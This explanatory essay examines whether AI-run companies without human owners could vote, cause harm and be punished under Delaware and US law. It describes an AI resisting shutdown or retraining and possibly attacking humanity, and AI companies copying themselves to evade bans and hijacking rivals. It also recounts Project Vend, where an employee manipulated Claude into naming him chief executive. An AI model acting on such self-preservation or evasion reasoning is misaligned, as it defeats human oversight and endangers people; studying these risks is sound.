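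In 2023, the mayor of Seaford, a Delaware city of about 8,000 people, cast the deciding vote for a charter amendment that would let companies vote in all city elections. He said it would give a voice to business owners who had invested in the city. There were 234 entities with headquarters in Seaford, according to CBS News' *A Delaware city is set to give corporations the right to vote*, and only 340 people had voted in that April's election. The amendment also needed a two-thirds majority in the state legislature. LegiScan's *DE HB121* (2023) records that it failed in the state House by 22 votes to 18 on 29 June and passed by 35 to 6 the next day. It then went to a Senate committee and never came out.

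A memberless LLC might be able to vote in Fenwick Island, because the charter provisions that the court quotes don't restrict who owns or controls an entity. A Delaware LLC run by software could buy a cottage, register and pay a citizen to cast its ballot. Gaining more votes would be harder than copying the software. Each new LLC would need a share in some property, and also its own citizen, because nobody may vote more than once in a town election, according to Spotlight Delaware.

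The court case over Fenwick Island's elections supports Yampolskiy more than the towns' rules do. The Delaware branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Fenwick Island in December 2025, arguing that votes from artificial entities dilute human votes. Judge Craig Karsnitz dismissed the case in May 2026. The state constitution requires elections to be "free and equal", and he found these elections equal because each person and each entity had one vote of the same weight. That reasoning would not protect human voters against copied AI programs, since 268 million programs with one vote each would also satisfy it.

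While answering an argument about who should be able to vote, Karsnitz also noted that Delaware's business statutes define "person" to include LLCs and trusts. Chesterman fears this kind of slippage between two meanings of personhood. But Karsnitz did not base the decision on these definitions, and he expressly declined to say whether the constitution requires or forbids votes for entities. He admitted it was frightening to imagine HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, controlling a small town, but called this "the stuff of science fiction" and left the policy to legislators.

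The ACLU appealed, and Bouthier (2026) reports in *Delaware Supreme Court pauses appeal on corporations voting* that the court put the appeal on hold in November. In June the state legislature passed a constitutional amendment that would reserve the vote for "natural persons", but it must pass the amendment a second time before it takes effect. The amendment would take the vote away from Fenwick Island's trusts and LLCs, and deny it to any company that a program might one day run there.

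## What harm could an AI-run company do?

Yampolskiy thinks an AI-run company could do a great deal of damage under existing laws, although software would need new laws before it could vote. The kind of damage would depend on the goal written into the company's algorithm.

### Selfish memes

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins described animal bodies as vehicles through which genes get copied. He also coined the word "meme" for an idea that spreads from mind to mind and competes with other ideas. Yampolskiy's selfish meme is an idea that has a company as its vehicle.

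Suppose a founder requires an LLC to follow a program that ranks every possible decision by how many people it would convert to a particular religion. The LLC would then hire, invest and advertise to make converts, and would seek profit only to fund that. Yampolskiy's own examples of what could drive such a company include Islam, communism, utilitarianism, the cartoon frog Pepe and the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so even a very capable program could pursue a silly one.

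Companies with fixed purposes already exist. A benefit corporation's charter commits it to some public good as well as to profit, and a charity exists only for its stated purposes. LoPucki points out that a nonprofit can even have no members, leaving its board to choose new directors. But those directors are human, and they can notice that a purpose has become pointless or cruel. Donors don't always welcome this flexibility, because charities often spend gifts on things the donors never chose. LoPucki suggests that an algorithm might follow a philanthropist's instructions more closely. It would follow a dead racist's instructions just as closely, or those of someone who wanted to control their descendants in ways that inheritance law forbids.

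Yampolskiy expects companies with different memes to compete as organisms do, and to hijack one another by breaking into a rival's computers and replacing its goal. Such hijacking is plausible because a memberless LLC has nobody inside with the authority to throw hackers out and undo their changes, as an ordinary company's directors can. Its operating agreement could specify the program exactly, so that a tampered version's decisions didn't count, but somebody would still have to notice the tampering and go to court.

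The comparison with evolution is looser. An LLC whose goal was to win converts would copy itself only if that produced more converts. Over time, though, companies whose goals favoured copying would become more common than the rest, whatever their founders had intended.

### Legal-system hacking

Yampolskiy compares the ways such a company might attack the legal system to computer hacking. A superintelligent lawyer might find flaws in a statute similar to "zero-day" flaws, which hackers prize because the software's maker doesn't yet know about them. The company might also flood a court with frivolous lawsuits, as hackers flood websites with requests to knock them offline. It could write contracts with hidden traps, or search people's records for tax evasion and speeding and threaten to take them to court. Yampolskiy puts the American tax code at almost 4,000 pages, or 75,000 with official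 explanations and rulings, more than any one person can read.

The flood of lawsuits is the weakest of these ideas. Yampolskiy writes that companies can act as their own lawyers, but American courts generally don't allow it. The Supreme Court confirmed in Rowland v. California Men's Colony (1993) that a corporation can appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer. Lawyers who sign frivolous or false papers risk penalties. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), for example, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A person can sue without a lawyer and have AI write the papers, so anyone who wanted to flood the courts would do better without a company.

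Unknown loopholes are a more serious worry, because AI is already very good at finding flaws in software. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article about conflict between people and AI, gives the example of Mythos. Anthropic announced this model in April 2026 but considered it too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at hacking.

A legal flaw is less dependable than a software flaw for someone trying to exploit it, because a judge can reject a clever argument, while a computer runs whatever code it receives. Federal tax law, for example, denies the benefit of many schemes that have no substantial purpose besides saving tax. But legislatures are slow to repair loopholes. Delaware took more than a year to change Newark's charter after a developer used companies to vote 31 times.

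An AI-run company could also harm people by hiding traps in contracts. American courts usually judge an agreement by what the parties wrote and did, so a person who signed without spotting the trap might be bound by it. That person could argue that the company had deceived them or that the term was outrageously unfair, and a judge might agree.

That safeguard would weaken if contracts became computer code, as Yampolskiy expects. In 2016, someone exploited a flaw in the code of the DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and took cryptocurrency worth about $50 million. Most of Ethereum's users agreed to change the ledger to reverse the transfer, which no court had done.

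Yampolskiy's remedy is Legal Safety, his legal version of computer security. He predicts that every type of cyberattack will have a counterpart in law, but he doesn't describe in any detail how Legal Safety would work. Software companies hire people to attack their products before release, and a legislature could copy this fairly cheaply by having AI search a tax bill for loopholes before the vote. Fixing the loopholes would be harder because each fix needs a majority, and publishing a list of unfixed loopholes would help people exploit them.

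### A million dollars for 150 years

A company doesn't die, so it can invest for much longer than a person can. Yampolskiy calculates that a million dollars, invested for 150 years at the rate of return of the past century, would grow to $1.6 trillion before adjusting for inflation. This implies a return of about 10% a year:

$1,000,000 × 1.10¹⁵⁰ ≈ $1.6 trillion

If inflation averaged 3%, prices would rise about 84-fold over the same period, and the fortune would be worth about $19 billion in today's money. If the company also paid the 21% federal corporate tax on its whole return every year, its growth rate would fall to 7.9%, and it would end up with about $1.1 billion in today's money, far less than some living people have.

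The plan also does not require AI. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend out at interest for 200 years. By 1990, Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, although the cities had spent part of the money after the first century, as Franklin had instructed. At 10% a year, each bequest would have grown to hundreds of billions of dollars.

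Yampolskiy also suggests that an AI-run company could get rich much faster by using free robotic labour to undercut its rivals until it had a monopoly. That is a better reason to worry about its wealth, but the scenario depends on the AI being very good at business.

### Why someone would launch one

Most people who built a profitable AI business would want to keep the profits, but LoPucki argues that some would give up control anyway. The article's examples include terrorists, but also founders who might want the company to promote their products, post fake reviews, manipulate share prices or harass their opponents. Others might give up control out of curiosity, as people have written computer viruses that earned them nothing.

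A founder who wanted to avoid liability could give the algorithm a general goal, such as making as much money as possible, and then walk away. If the algorithm committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it. They might have to settle for a lesser charge of recklessly launching the algorithm.

Bayern has argued that a program gains little from such a company, since it could do nearly all the same things with one willing human partner. LoPucki gives three reasons why the company would be more dangerous without the human:

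- **Ruthlessness.** Almost any human partner would refuse to do certain things. A program without sympathy would have no such limit unless somebody had programmed one.
- **Lack of deterrability.** The police can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and relatives can make their disapproval felt. An algorithmic entity risks only the resources it spends.
- **Replication.** A program can form a new company and copy itself into it, so a court that closed one company would leave the others running. A human who wanted to do this would have to recruit and trust other people, or else control every company personally and risk a court treating them all as one.

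Replication also lets a program hedge against new laws. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. If a program had a company in each, one would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that all ten companies were banned would be about 35%. But a scandal bad enough to produce one ban would probably produce several, which would make the strategy less reliable.

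The police would also have to find these companies. LoPucki complained in 2018 that most American states did not ask who controlled the companies they registered. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report this to the federal government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

### Can the law punish or close such a company?

Courts can hold an AI-run company liable and a state can dissolve it, so Yampolskiy is wrong about the law when he says that algorithmic entities "can't be legally punished, or terminated". Bayern points out that a memberless LLC, like any other LLC, is liable for its torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) and breaches of contract. If its delivery drone hit a car, the driver could sue the company and collect from its assets.

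Bayern thinks judges could go further and act against the software itself, for example by ordering the seizure of the cryptographic keys that control its money. Besides a careless founder, anyone who helped keep a dangerous system running might be liable. States could also require autonomous LLCs to provide a digital address for court papers and pay any judgments against them as a condition of staying in business.

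These powers help compensate victims and stop a known offender. They are less useful against a company that has hidden or already spent its money. Yampolskiy imagines a "suicidal corporation", which another company creates to break the law and then disappear. Human criminals use short-lived shell companies in much the same way. Investigators sometimes trace the money back to a person, but with an algorithmic entity they might find only another program.

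Criminal law has another gap, because American courts usually convict a company based on what its human employees or agents did and intended, and a memberless LLC might have none who knew what the program was doing. Bayern acknowledges this problem for fraud, which requires human intent, but does not resolve it.

Whether punishment could deter the program would depend on how the program worked. A fine would not change the output of a random number generator, but a capable program with the goal of making converts would have a reason to avoid fines, because they would leave it less money to pursue that goal. LoPucki partly concedes this. He says nobody can deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, but he leaves open whether one could be deterred from particular means.

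### The case for giving AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, turn this point into an argument for AI rights. They discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people and pursue its own long-term plans. Under current law, such an AI would be its developer's property. If its goals differed from the developer's, the developer would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI would have a reason to resist. Further penalties would hardly deter an AI that already expected to be switched off.

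They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. A peace treaty would not help, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the destroyed side could not sue.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for injuries. People could then trade with them in deals small enough for a court to enforce, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. As the expected gains from future trade grew, attacking would become less attractive. Courts could also fine an AI, since it would own property, and the law could make its rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous.

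In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% on average from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%.

They acknowledge that the argument has limits. An AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself, and had no use for human labour, would gain nothing from trade. Even in the favourable version of their model, attacking remains each side's best response if it expects the other to attack. Their comparison with companies also has a weakness. AI Frontiers points out that penalties deter companies because the people inside them fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. An AI would have to respond to the penalties itself.

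A memberless LLC would give an AI almost exactly the private-law capacities that Salib and Goldstein recommend, but without the restrictions they consider necessary. They would deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or have comprehensive privacy, because all three could make conflict more likely. In Bayern's design, the program can form new companies at any time, and the LLC's operating agreement stays private. So someone who accepted Salib and Goldstein's whole argument could still want to ban memberless LLCs.

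### How well does AI run a business?

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the best-documented trial. In the first phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a version of the AI model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

The second phase used newer models and better tools. By December 2025, Claudius rarely had a loss-making week and had expanded to New York and London. Requiring it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer was one of the most effective changes. Adding an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped much less. Cash was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

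Claudius and Cash were about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance when an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage. These mistakes are evidence that an AI-run company may break the law because nobody has told it what the law is. They are weaker evidence of how well an AI could use the law now, because later models are much more capable.

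In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, an AI agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna interviewed and hired the staff. It also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, including many candles (Bloomberg Law, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. An early account, *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, put the shop's revenue at $2,000.

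Even so, the experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year, Lichtenberg reported in June in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). Humans did a lot of the work in the original experiment, although he describes the idea as an AI running a business "with no human input". Anthropic says that people stocked the shelves and that Claudius had to check with a human before every purchase. At Andon Market, human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

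Hired workers could do those jobs for a memberless LLC too. The bigger difference is that humans own and supervise the businesses in these trials. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease themselves, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*.

### Which harms need a company without owners?

Some of the harms on Yampolskiy's list don't need a company. A program could blackmail people over their tax returns and collect the money in bitcoin, but it would have trouble spending it. LoPucki observes that a program without a legal identity can't open a bank account, rent an office or sue a supplier. It could pose as a human, but that would be fraud, and someone would eventually want to meet the person. A company solves the problem legally, because business people are used to dealing with companies through representatives who change.

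However, an AI could do most of this harm through a company owned by a human. The company could exploit tax loopholes, write unfair contracts, drive out competitors and pay for political advertisements. An owner who profited from this might have little wish to stop it, and an owner who never checked what the program was doing would be no better a safeguard.

An ownerless company is needed only for harms that continue because nobody has the right to intervene. A creed written into the algorithm could outlast everyone who believed in it, and a hijacked company could stay hijacked. Project Vend had a small example of a takeover that people were able to reverse. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for that name, then proposed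 changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius apparently confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir himself now had the job. The project's supervisors took back control and gave the job to Seymour Cash. In the case of the onions, an outsider could have done what the employee did there, since it took only a message about the law. But removing Mihir took someone with authority over Claudius, and a memberless LLC would have had no such person.
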